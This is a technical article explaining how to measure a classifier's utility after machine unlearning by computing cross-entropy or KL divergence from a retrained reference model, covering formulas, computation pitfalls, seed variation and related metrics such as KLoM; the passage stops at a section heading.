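# Cross-entropy distance from a retrained model as a measure of utility after machine unlearning

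## Machine unlearning and the retrained model as a reference

Machine unlearning edits a trained model so that it behaves as if it had been trained without some of its data. The edit can damage the rest of the model, and researchers usually check for damage by measuring accuracy on a test set. They can also train a second model from scratch without the unwanted data and compare the two models' output probabilities on each input. The average difference is the cross-entropy distance. Researchers interpret a small distance as a sign that the edit preserved the model's general ability.

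Demand for unlearning came first from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people require an organisation to erase their personal data, and California and Canada have similar provisions. In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) described erasure as one of the GDPR rights that people exercise most often. Deleting a record from a database does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Neural networks memorise some of their training examples, so an outsider can sometimes infer from a model's outputs whether a given record was in the training data. An earlier report, EDPB (2025), treats erasure together with rectification, since correcting a record means erasing the old version and adding the new one. It describes the available techniques as early-stage academic research.

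Developers may also want to remove data for reasons unrelated to anyone's rights. The training set may contain mislabelled examples, examples planted by an attacker, or text from which a language model could learn how to make a biological agent. The motive affects what counts as success. For planted or erroneous data, according to *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026), evaluators often measure how far attacks on the model stop working while its utility holds up. Privacy deletions are commonly held to the stricter standard of a model retrained without the data. That standard suits dangerous knowledge least well, because a model retrained without certain documents may still piece together the same content from others.

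### Retraining and its cost

Retraining means deleting the unwanted examples and running the same training procedure from scratch on the rest. The deleted examples cannot influence the new model because it was not trained on them. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, treat this as a certificate of removal for the person who owned the data. Inspecting the weights could not provide the same assurance because, as they point out, two models can have different weights after training on the same data, or the same weights after training on different data.

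The main obstacle to retraining is its cost. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs behind its released models. That sum covers more than one model, but even a fraction of it is out of proportion to one person's deletion request. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* that organisations therefore often collect requests and process them in batches. Because many unlearning methods need the data they are meant to remove, that data can stay in storage for months after its owner asked for deletion.

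Bourtoule and colleagues proposed SISA, an exact method that is faster than full retraining. It splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and retrains only the model whose shard held the deleted example. The provider must have trained this way from the start, and the speedup is smaller on harder tasks. In their tests, SISA was 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a simple dataset of purchases and 1.36 times faster on ImageNet, a large image collection.

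Most current methods are approximate. They adjust the trained model, for instance by briefly training it further. On small benchmarks, though, full retraining is quick. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026) used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Training their original network took 7 minutes 46 seconds, retraining without the deleted images took 4 minutes 46 seconds, and their unlearning method took about 3 minutes. Researchers can therefore easily produce a reference model while developing a method on such benchmarks, but this is mostly impractical for operators who would apply the method to large models.

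### Definitions

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the training data and $A$ the training procedure. The forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$ contains the training examples to remove, and the retain set $\mathcal{D}_r$ contains the rest.

- The original model, $A(\mathcal{D})$, is the network trained on all the data, before any unlearning.
- The retrained model, $A(\mathcal{D}_r)$, is a network trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Papers also call it the oracle, the gold standard or simply Retrain.
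- The unlearned model, $U(A(\mathcal{D}), \mathcal{D}_f, \mathcal{D}_r)$, is what an unlearning method $U$ produces by editing the original model.

The unlearned model should be as close as possible to the retrained one. But the initial weights and the order of the examples depend on a random seed, so two retrained models differ from each other, and $A(\mathcal{D}_r)$ is a distribution over models. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore ask that unlearning produce the same distribution of models as training without the deleted data.

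Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, relax this demand. Their paper reports on a competition in which nearly 1,200 teams tried to remove some users' photographs from a network that estimates age from faces. A method is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning, by their definition, if for every set $R$ of possible models

$$\Pr[A(\mathcal{D}_r) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[U(A(\mathcal{D}), \mathcal{D}_f, \mathcal{D}_r) \in R] + \delta,$$

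and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. When both are small, nobody can reliably tell whether a given model came from retraining or from editing. For approximate methods the true values are generally unknown, and estimating them from the weights is impractical because networks have so many. The competition's organisers therefore trained many models of each kind and compared their outputs.

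The cross-entropy distance also compares outputs rather than weights, but it is a much weaker test than the definition. It covers a chosen set of inputs and usually one or a few models of each kind, so a small value cannot prove that two distributions of models are equal. Comparing weights has limitations too. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) reports one divergence between histograms of the two models' weights and another between their predictions, and warns that the histogram divergence does not establish that the models function alike.

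Unlearning tasks differ in what the forget set contains. In class removal, it contains every training example of one or more classes, such as all the trucks, while in random removal it contains a random share of the training examples, regardless of class. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) also distinguishes "class-wise" from "random-subset" forgetting. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) study both in *Representation Unlearning*. They remove 1 of 10 classes from CIFAR-10, 5 of 100 from CIFAR-100, and 10 of 200 from Tiny ImageNet for class removal, and 10% of the training examples for random removal.

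Class removal tends to be the easier of the two. In *CoUn* (2025), further training on the retained images alone was enough to bring a network close to the retrained model when the truck class was removed. *CoUn* attributes this to forgotten and retained images being less entangled when a whole class is removed.

### Forgetting and utility

An evaluation of unlearning has to establish whether the influence of the forget set is gone and, separately, how well the unlearned model still does everything outside the removal request. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) calls the first effectiveness and the second utility.

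Successful forgetting looks different depending on which data is removed. After class removal, the retrained model has seen no examples of the class, so its accuracy on that class is about zero. After random removal, it still classifies most of the forgotten examples correctly because it trained on similar ones. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues removed a random eighth of the CIFAR-10 training images, and their retrained model classified 86.32% of the forgotten images correctly, close to its 85.91% on test images. The original model, which had trained on the forgotten images, scored 100% on them. Reducing that accuracy to zero would leave the model much further from the retrained one than not editing it at all. In *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026) object for this reason to methods that simply make a model worse on the forget set.

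Evaluators test forgetting with forget accuracy (the share of correct answers on forgotten data or classes) or with membership inference attacks, which use a model's outputs to guess whether an example was in its training data. They mostly measure utility by accuracy on retained data or classes and on test data. For example, the competition's score multiplied forgetting quality by the ratio of the unlearned model's accuracy to the retrained model's accuracy on the retain set, and by the same ratio on the test set.

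The cross-entropy distance measures utility when it is computed on inputs that the model should still handle. The same kind of calculation measures forgetting when it is computed on the forget set, and Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues use it that way. A reported value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were used.

### What accuracy keeps and what it discards

For each input, a classifier first computes one score per class, known as a logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

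$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to one.

Suppose a retrained model with three classes (car, garbage truck and carrot) gives a photograph of a BMW scores of 4, 2 and −1. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 7.4 and 0.4, and dividing each by their total gives the first row below. The other two rows are invented outputs of two unlearned models.

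| Model | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.876 | 0.118 | 0.006 |
| Unlearned, method A | 0.560 | 0.430 | 0.010 |
| Unlearned, method B | 0.560 | 0.010 | 0.430 |

Accuracy depends only on whether the class with the largest probability in each row matches the label. All three models classify the photograph correctly, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. Yet method A has greatly reduced the model's confidence, and method B has also moved the second-largest probability from garbage truck to carrot.

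In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) argue that the probabilities a network assigns to wrong answers reveal a lot about how it generalises. Given a photograph of a BMW, a good network assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". Their experiments on handwritten digits support this. A small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 test errors, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the softened probabilities of a larger network, which itself made 67. They also note that differences among probabilities very close to zero have hardly any influence on cross-entropy, so it misses some of this information.

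### The case for comparing probabilities

The comparison needs no labels because it uses only the two models' outputs on the same inputs. Someone with unlabelled images and no budget for annotation can still run it.

Cross-entropy distance from the retrained model also registers changes that leave the top class the same. *OSR* (2026) adopts a divergence from the retrained model to look "beyond the top label", and Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues give the same reason for using KL divergence, which is closely related to cross-entropy. On one of their test images, a car, the original model's confidence was 0.998, the retrained model's was 0.991 and the unlearned model's was 0.672. They flag a misclassification in another image but not in this one, so all three models apparently recognised the car, and accuracy would record no change. A drop of that size matters in a system that passes doubtful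 cases to a person. Models with equal accuracy can also give different answers. If two models are each right 86% of the time and their errors never coincide, they disagree on 28% of inputs.

Accuracy and the distance can favour different models, because the most accurate model is not always the one closest to the retrained model. In the same CIFAR-10 experiment, the original model reached 89.87% accuracy on test images, about four points above the retrained model, which was trained on fewer images and for fewer epochs (35 against 50). The original model also correctly classified one forgotten photograph of a bird, which both the retrained and the unlearned model called a cat. Accuracy counts the unlearned model's answer as an error, although it matches the result of retraining.

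It is debatable whether that target suits a question about utility. An operator who cares only about the quality of the service would want to keep the extra four points, but the difference would still count against the model under this measure. The measure also requires the retrained model, which unlearning is meant to avoid building. The retrained model would be the natural guide for the edit in Mirlach and colleagues' method, but nobody would have it in practice, so they use the original model's predictions on held-out images instead.

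Almudévar and Ortega call this distance Test CE and report it alongside accuracy for every method they compare. They take lower values to indicate "better preservation of general model utility", but in their results Test CE and retain accuracy on test examples do not always rank the methods in the same order.

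## How to compute the distance

The calculation needs the two trained classifiers, one fixed list of test inputs, and a formula that turns each pair of outputs into a single number.

### The procedure

1. Fix the test inputs and their preprocessing. Random crops and flips must be off, or the two models will see different versions of the same image. Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026), in *SUPREME*, a software framework for evaluating unlearning on image classifiers, disable them during evaluation for every method.
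2. Switch both models to evaluation mode, which turns off random components such as dropout, and run them on the same inputs in the same order.
3. Turn each model's scores into probabilities with the softmax, keeping the logarithms.
4. Compute the divergence between the two sets of probabilities for each input.
5. Average over the inputs.
6. Repeat the whole experiment with other random seeds, and report the mean and standard deviation.

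In pseudocode:

```
for each seed s:
    original  = train(all data, s)
    retrained = train(retain set, s)
    unlearned = unlearn(original, forget set, s)
    total = 0
    for each test input x:
        log_p = log_softmax(retrained(x))
        log_q = log_softmax(unlearned(x))
        total += sum over classes i of
                 exp(log_p[i]) * (log_p[i] - log_q[i])
    distance[s] = total / number of test inputs
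report mean and standard deviation of distance
```

The retrained model's log-probabilities can be saved to a file and reused for every unlearning method under comparison. For 10,000 images and 200 classes, the file takes about 8 megabytes.

Software usually processes inputs in batches, and averaging the batch values can introduce a small error. Andreou and colleagues describe collecting a value per batch and averaging those, which gives the right answer only if the batches are equal in size or the average weights them by size. With 10,000 images in batches of 128, the last batch holds 16 images, and an unweighted average counts each of them eight times as much as any other image. Summing over all inputs and dividing once by the number of inputs, as above, avoids the problem.

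### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Let $p$ be the retrained model's probabilities for one input and $q$ the unlearned model's. Three quantities matter:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how undecided the retrained model is. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$ for $K$ classes, when all classes are equally likely. The cross-entropy $H(p,q)$ replaces the probabilities inside the logarithm with the unlearned model's. The KL divergence is the difference between the two, so

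$$H(p,q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q).$$

With natural logarithms, all three are in nats. Multiplying by 1.443 converts nats to bits, the unit for base-2 logarithms.

Suppose the retrained model gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the unlearned model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

| Class | $p$ | $q$ | $-p \ln p$ | $-p \ln q$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.250 | 0.358 | 0.108 |
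| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.322 | 0.241 | −0.081 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.000 |
| Sum | | | 0.802 | 0.829 | 0.027 |

The cross-entropy is 0.829 nats, of which 0.802 is the retrained model's own entropy. Only 0.027 comes from the difference between the models. If the unlearned model matched the retrained one exactly, the cross-entropy would still be 0.802, while the KL divergence would be zero. The KL form is therefore the better definition of the distance. Over $N$ test inputs it is

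$$d = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_n) \parallel q(x_n)\big).$$

The three-class example is also a convenient test for new code. Another is to compute the distance from a model to itself, which should be zero up to rounding.

### What the published Test CE measures

Almudévar and Ortega give no formula for Test CE and do not state which model comes first in the cross-entropy. Their main tables describe it as the cross-entropy "with the Retrain baseline", which suggests $H(p,q)$. But the retrained model's own score is 0.00 on all three datasets. Raw cross-entropy could give that score only if the retrained model put all its probability on one class for every test image, which is implausible for a network that misclassifies about 40% of the retained-class test images in Tiny ImageNet.

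The appendix calls the quantity "Cross-Entropy divergence". It also repeats one of the main experiments and reports nearly the same values, such as 0.80 in both places for random removal on CIFAR-100, so the two captions evidently refer to the same calculation. Test CE is most likely a KL divergence, but it could be raw cross-entropy, with the zeros in the retrained row entered by convention.

The phrase "relative to" the baseline, which also appears in the text, allows a third reading. Test CE could be the unlearned model's ordinary test loss minus the retrained model's, which would again put zeros in the retrained row. This is unlikely given SISA's results after class removal on Tiny ImageNet. Its accuracy on retained classes is 58.9%, against 59.7% for retraining, but its Test CE is 1.87. Two models with nearly equal accuracy rarely differ by 1.87 nats in average loss, though their predictions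 on individual images can easily differ that much.

The paper links to a code repository on GitHub that would settle the question, but an attempt to open it in December 2026 failed.

If the retrained model is the first argument, the ambiguity affects ratios between methods but not their ranking or the gaps between them. The retrained model's entropy is then the same for every method, so raw cross-entropy exceeds KL divergence by the same amount for each. For random removal on CIFAR-10, the two lowest values are 0.13 and 0.18. The gap is 0.05 whether these are raw cross-entropies or KL divergences. But if they are raw cross-entropies, up to 0.13 of each could be entropy, and the second method might be many times further from the retrained model than the first.

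### Which model comes first

KL divergence is not symmetric. In the three-class example, putting the unlearned model first gives 0.029 instead of 0.027. The gap grows when one model is much more confident than the other:

| Retrained model | Unlearned model | Retrained first | Unlearned first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.571 | 0.621 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.621 | 1.571 |

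In the first row, the retrained model splits its probability between two classes, and the unlearned model gives one of them almost none. When the retrained model comes first in the formula, each class is weighted by that model's probability, so the formula heavily penalises an unlearned model that gives very little probability to a class the retrained model rates as plausible. When the unlearned model comes first, the formula heavily penalises it for giving probability to classes that have almost none under the retrained model, as in the second row.

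Putting the retrained model's distribution first in the cross-entropy is the better default, because the same probabilities then weight the log terms for every unlearning method. Distillation usually uses this order too, with the reference model's output as the target. *Learning with Unlearning* uses it in a training loss that pulls an edited network back towards its earlier behaviour.

For raw cross-entropy, the order of the models matters because $H(q,p)$, which puts the unlearned model first, is not smallest when the models agree. If the retrained model outputs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, an identical unlearned model scores 0.802, but one that puts all its probability on the first class scores 0.357. Minimising $H(q,p)$ would therefore reward overconfidence.

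It is possible to swap $p$ and $q$ in code without noticing. In PyTorch, a machine-learning library, `kl_div` takes the logarithms of $q$ first and $p$ second, and returns $\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q)$. By default, it divides by the number of classes as well as the number of inputs, which makes a ten-class result ten times too small. The option `batchmean` divides by the number of inputs only.

### Very small probabilities

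If the unlearned model gives a class zero probability and the retrained model does not, the KL divergence is infinite. Programmers often prevent this by clipping, which raises any probability below a small floor to that floor. The choice of floor affects the result. If the retrained model gives a class probability 0.01 and the unlearned model gives it zero, that class contributes 0.138 nats with a floor of $10^{-8}$ and 0.230 nats with a floor of $10^{-12}$. The difference of 0.092 nats is more than three times the whole distance in the three-class example.

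Most zeros are rounding artefacts. In 32-bit arithmetic, the softmax returns exactly zero for a class whose score is roughly 100 below the highest. Computing the logarithm directly from the scores avoids this:

$$\ln q_i = z_i - z_{\max} - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j - z_{\max}}.$$

This is what `log_softmax` does, and it usually makes clipping unnecessary. Anyone who clips anyway should report the floor.

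Published values show that the floor can matter. In Almudévar and Ortega's class-removal experiment, EMMN, a method that works without the retained data, severely damages the Tiny ImageNet classifier, and its Test CE is 21.77. A floor of $10^{-8}$ would cap the value for any input at 18.4 nats, so their code must have used a much lower floor or none. A lab that repeated the experiment with that floor would report a smaller number for the same damage. A model that gave all 200 classes equal probability would have a cross-entropy of 5.3 nats. EMMN's network does far worse because it makes wrong predictions with high confidence.

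### Temperature

Dividing all scores by a temperature $T$ above 1 before the softmax flattens the probabilities. Distillation uses this to give unlikely classes more influence during training. For measurement, $T$ should be 1, or whatever value the deployed system uses, so that the probabilities measured are the ones users receive.

A higher temperature can make damage look smaller. The retrained model's scores for the photograph of the BMW are 4, 2 and −1. If the unlearned model's scores are half as large, at 2, 1 and −0.5, the distance is 0.105 nats at $T = 1$ and 0.026 at $T = 4$. Choosing a separate temperature for each model would be worse. Setting $T = 2$ for the retrained model and $T = 1$ for the unlearned one would bring the distance to zero, even though the unlearned model is less confident.

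### When the retrained model has no output for the forgotten class

After class removal, some practitioners retrain a network with fewer outputs, so a ten-class original model is compared with a nine-class reference. Others keep all ten outputs and retrain the network without examples of the missing class. Almudévar and Ortega apparently kept all the outputs, at least on CIFAR-100. Their retrained model classifies 1.1% of test images from the forgotten classes correctly, which it could not do without outputs for those classes.

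If the retrained model has no outputs for the forgotten classes, there are two ways to compare it with the unlearned model. The first treats the retrained model's probability for each forgotten class as zero. The second deletes the forgotten classes from the unlearned model's output and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. The rescaled probabilities are the model's prediction given that the answer is one of the retained classes. *Learning with Unlearning* uses the second method on the older network when it serves as a teacher, by setting the scores of forgotten classes to minus infinity before the softmax.

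The two comparisons differ by a simple term. Let $q(F)$ be the total probability that the unlearned model still gives to the forgotten classes, and $\tilde q$ its rescaled output. Since $q_i = \tilde q_i \, (1 - q(F))$ for every retained class,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) = \mathrm{KL}(p \parallel \tilde q) - \ln\big(1 - q(F)\big).$$

For example, suppose the retrained model gives two retained classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the unlearned model gives them 0.6 and 0.15, with the remaining 0.25 on the forgotten class. After rescaling, the unlearned model's probabilities are also 0.8 and 0.2, so the masked distance is zero. The unmasked distance is $-\ln 0.75 = 0.288$. The masked distance alone would not show that the unlearned model still gives a quarter of its probability to the forgotten class, so it is best to report both terms.

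This works only with the retrained model first. In the opposite order, any probability left on a forgotten class makes the divergence infinite.

### Other measures of the same difference

Papers report several related quantities, sometimes under similar names. The last column below gives each one's value for the three-class example.

| Measure | Formula for one input | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
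| Cross-entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i$ | $H(p)$ to $\infty$ | 0.829 |
| KL, retrained first | $\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q)$ | 0 to $\infty$ | 0.027 |
| KL, unlearned first | $\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p)$ | 0 to $\infty$ | 0.029 |
| Symmetric KL | $\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p)$ | 0 to $\infty$ | 0.056 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p \parallel m) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(q \parallel m)$, with $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$ | 0 to $\ln 2$ | 0.007 |
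| Activation distance | $\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2}$ | 0 to $\sqrt 2$ | 0.141 |
| Difference in label loss | $\ln p_y - \ln q_y$, with $y$ the correct class | $-\infty$ to $\infty$ | 0.154, −0.405 or 0 |

The value of the "predictive" KL divergence in *Learning with Unlearning* depends on which model comes first. Newatia and colleagues use symmetric KL on retained and forgotten data, and list the value on forgotten data as FSKL. Symmetric KL adds the divergences in both directions, so the order of the models doesn't matter. It penalises the unlearned model for giving an output either too much or too little probability, but it is infinite if one model gives zero probability to an output and the other doesn't. Some authors halve the sum, which would turn 0.056 into 0.028.

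Andreou and colleagues include Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two. It is never infinite, so it needs no clipping. They give its range as 0 to 1, which implies base-2 logarithms; in those units the example's divergence is 0.010. Because the measure has an upper limit, badly damaged models get nearly the same value. If the retrained model is certain of one class, an unlearned model that gives this class a probability of one in a thousand has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, and one that gives it one in a billion has a KL divergence of 20.7 nats. Their Jensen–Shannon divergences are 0.689 and 0.693 nats.

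The same framework includes activation distance, the straight-line distance between the two probability vectors. Over a test set, the formula squares the distances, averages them and takes the square root. In the class-removal experiment on photographs of celebrities, the reported activation distance between the retrained ResNet-18 and a fine-tuned one is 1.04, which is larger than this definition allows. The retrained model classifies 97.41% of the retained-class test images correctly and the fine-tuned one 99.94%, so both must be right on at least 97.35% of the images. Two probability vectors with the same top class are always less than 1 apart, so the activation distance can be at most about 1.01. Some step of the calculation must differ from the printed definition. Comparing the models' outputs on different images is one mistake that could produce values this large, and it would corrupt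 a KL divergence in the same way.

The difference in label loss is the easiest of these to confuse with the cross-entropy distance, because the training loss for classifiers is also called cross-entropy. That loss is $-\ln q_y$, where $y$ is the correct class, and it does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes. In the three-class example, if class 3 is correct, both models assign it probability 0.1, so their losses are equal even though their predictions differ.

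The invented methods A and B from the earlier table both give "car" a probability of 0.560, so both have a label loss of 0.580. But A is 0.236 nats from the retrained model, while B, which gives "carrot" the second-highest probability, is 0.658 nats away.

Averaging over a test set can also hide differences between the models, because positive and negative differences in label loss cancel. Suppose the retrained model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one image and 0.6 on another, and the unlearned model does the reverse. With two classes, the average losses are identical, but the average KL divergence is 0.269.

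On a large test set, the average difference in label loss approaches the distance if the true labels occur as often as the retrained model predicts for each input. In the three-class example, the differences in label loss are 0.154, −0.405 and 0 for the three possible labels. Weighting them by the retrained model's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.027, which is the KL divergence. The two measures generally differ in practice because real networks are often overconfident.

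## Choosing the reference model and the test inputs

Measuring the distance requires choosing a retrained model as the reference and a set of inputs to run through both models. Either choice can change the result considerably.

### The seed-to-seed distance

Two networks trained on the same retain set with different random seeds give different probabilities, so the distance between them, called the seed-to-seed distance, is above zero. If one is the reference, the other is as good a result as unlearning could produce, because neither trained on the forget set. When the seed-to-seed distance is 0.5 nats, an unlearned model that scores 0.5 is as close to the reference as another retrained model would be. The same score would be ten times the distance that changing the seed produces if that distance were 0.05 nats.

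The seed-to-seed distance can be large even when both models are accurate, because networks that fit all their training images tend to be very confident even when they are wrong. Suppose two such models predict different classes on 6% of the test images, with an average divergence of 8 nats on those images. Those images alone add 0.48 nats to the distance. A divergence of 8 nats arises when the reference assigns a probability close to 1 to a class and the other model assigns that class about 0.0003.

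To measure it, train $m$ models on the retain set with the same settings and different seeds, and save their outputs on the test inputs. Then compute the distance for every pair in both directions, since KL divergence is not symmetric, and average:

$$s = \frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{j \neq k} d(p_j, p_k).$$

Here $d(p_j, p_k)$ is the distance with model $j$ as the reference. Five models give 20 values, but these are not 20 independent measurements. Each model appears in eight of them, so one odd training run shifts eight values at once. A fairer error estimate leaves out one model at a time. If $s_{-k}$ is the average without model $k$, and $\bar s$ is the mean of these averages, the standard error is

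$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{m-1}{m} \sum_k (s_{-k} - \bar s)^2}.$$

Each unlearned model should also be compared with the retrained models from all other seeds. In Andreou and colleagues' experiment, the original and the retrained model in each run share a seed, which sets their initial weights. That could make them more alike than two retrained models with different seeds. Leaving out the same-seed pairs removes this possible advantage.

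An unlearned model can score below the seed-to-seed distance. Let $\bar p$ be the average of the retrained models' probabilities over all seeds. For any fixed unlearned model $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_p\,\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q) = \mathbb{E}_p\,\mathrm{KL}(p \parallel \bar p) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar p \parallel q).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every unlearning method. The second is zero when $q$ equals the average prediction, which a single retrained model rarely matches. Suppose half of the retrained models give two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other half give them 0.6 and 0.4. Two models from different halves are 0.269 nats apart on average. An unlearned model that outputs 0.75 and 0.25 is 0.063 nats from the retrained models on average. A score below the seed-to-seed distance therefore doesn't show that a method has outdone retraining, because the edit may only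 have made an overconfident model less confident.

### How many runs are enough

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, studied how far results depend on the seed. They trained image classifiers with 75 seeds, applied each unlearning method ten times to every trained network, and measured accuracy. With $I$ trained networks and $J$ unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

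$$\frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$ is the variance due to the training seed and $\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}$ the variance due to randomness in the unlearning step. Many papers repeat the unlearning step on a single trained network. This reduces only the second term, so even a thousand repeats would leave the first at full size.

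The number of networks needed varies greatly between methods. For class removal, Lanyon and colleagues calculated how many networks are needed to estimate retain accuracy with a 95% confidence interval one percentage point wide. Three of the methods they tested, Bad Teacher, UNSIR and Random Labels, needed one or two on average. Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which weakens the parameters most important to the forget set, needed more than 1,400. Accuracy varied less among retrained models than among unlearned models that started from different trained networks, so estimates for the retrained reference will often need fewer runs.

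These counts are for accuracy, and a divergence may vary more because it has no upper limit. The underlying rule works for any measure, though. With one unlearning run per network, a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs and a desired interval width of $W$, the number of networks is

$$I = \left(\frac{2 \times 1.96\,\sigma}{W}\right)^2.$$

If the distance has a standard deviation of 0.02 nats between runs, an interval 0.02 nats wide requires 16 networks, and one 0.04 nats wide requires four. Five seeds are a reasonable start because they give a rough $\sigma$, which can be used in the formula to check whether the gap between two methods is large enough to trust.

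Training models with more seeds does not reduce the error from a limited test set. In the example with 6% disagreement, the divergence has a standard deviation of about 1.9 nats across images, so its average over 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.019 nats. Comparing methods on the same images cancels part of this error.

A single run can give a very inaccurate estimate of utility. Andreou and colleagues removed a random 0.1% of their face photographs from a ResNet-18 by fine-tuning it on the rest. Over ten seeds, its test accuracy averaged 2.6 points below the retrained model's, with a standard deviation of 15 points. That spread comes from the initial weights, the data order, the choice of forget set and randomness in the unlearning step.

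Longer unlearning runs may need more seeds. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), four runs on a small language model stayed close for the first few unlearning steps and then drifted steadily apart. The results also depended on the order of the model's earlier training stages.

### The original model as a do-nothing baseline

Almudévar and Ortega report a Test CE for the original model as well as for the edited ones. For random removal of 10% of the training images, the original model's Test CE is 0.48 on CIFAR-10, 1.07 on CIFAR-100 and 1.72 on Tiny ImageNet. This model has not undergone unlearning and classifies all the retained training images correctly, so a high Test CE does not by itself show that a model has lost utility.

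The paper doesn't report the distance between two retrained models, so readers can't tell how much of these values comes from the seed. The 0.00 in the retrained row is probably the distance from each model to itself. If two retrained CIFAR-10 models are typically 0.45 nats apart, nearly all of the 0.48 is seed variation. If they are 0.10 apart, most of the 0.48 comes from the forgotten images or from other differences in training.

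For class removal, measuring the missing seed-to-seed distance may require no further training. Almudévar and Ortega removed the same class in all five of their seeds, so if they retrained once per seed, they already have five models trained on the same retain set. For random removal, they drew a new forget set for each seed, so their retrained models differ in both data and seed. Measuring the seed-to-seed distance in that case would require a second retrained model for at least some of the splits.

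The original model's score, which is the score for doing nothing, is still a useful baseline. A method that scores higher has moved the model further from the retrained one, as fine-tuning does on CIFAR-100 with a score of 1.43. A lower score means the model has moved closer, although more cautious predictions could account for some of the gain. If the baseline is close to the seed-to-seed distance, the distance on these inputs can reveal damage but not whether the edit achieved anything.

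### Comparing many models at once

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, deal with seed variation by comparing two groups of models. Their measure is the KL divergence of margins, or KLoM. A margin is a single number for how strongly a model favours the correct class over the others. The calculation has four steps:

1. Train 100 models on the retain set. Train another 100 on all the data and apply the unlearning method to each.
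2. For one input, collect the 100 margins from each group.
3. Limit the margins to between −100 and 100, and sort each group into a histogram with 20 bins.
4. Compute the KL divergence between the two histograms, with the retrained models first.

The result is one score per input. Georgiev and colleagues report the 95th percentile separately for forgotten, retained and validation examples, and the average across the three groups. The percentile helps identify methods that work for most examples but fail on a few. Like Almudévar and Ortega, they include the original model, and they found that earlier unlearning methods often did worse overall than leaving it unchanged.

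In KLoM, seed variation widens both histograms equally, so a second group of retrained models would score close to zero. The score would not be exactly zero, because KLoM assigns empty bins a probability of $10^{-5}$. A single retrained model in a bin with no unlearned models adds 0.07 to the score. The $10^{-5}$ value also caps the score at about 12.

Unlike some tests of forgetting, KLoM also penalises a network that has become useless. U-LiRA, for example, is a membership inference attack that checks whether forgotten examples can be told apart from examples the model never trained on. A network that gives the same output for every input passes this test almost perfectly. But its margins would be far from those of accurate retrained models, so its KLoM score would be high.

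KLoM has some drawbacks as a measure of utility. It needs labels and, like the difference in label loss, it ignores how a model divides probability among the wrong classes. Its bins may also be coarse. If they divide the range evenly, each is 10 units wide, and a fall in margin from 9 to 1 would not change the score. With margins in log-odds, the probability of the correct class would have dropped from 0.9999 to 0.73.

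The main obstacle is the compute needed to train 200 networks. Triantafillou and colleagues used 512 models of each kind in their competition and 1,024 in their later analysis. They found that reusing the same trained models across repeated evaluations kept the ranking of methods stable. The exception was the version that used the least compute, which started every unlearning run from one original model and underestimated the forgetting score of a leading method. They also note that approximate unlearning loses its purpose if checking it takes more compute than retraining.

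### Closer to the retrained model or to the original?

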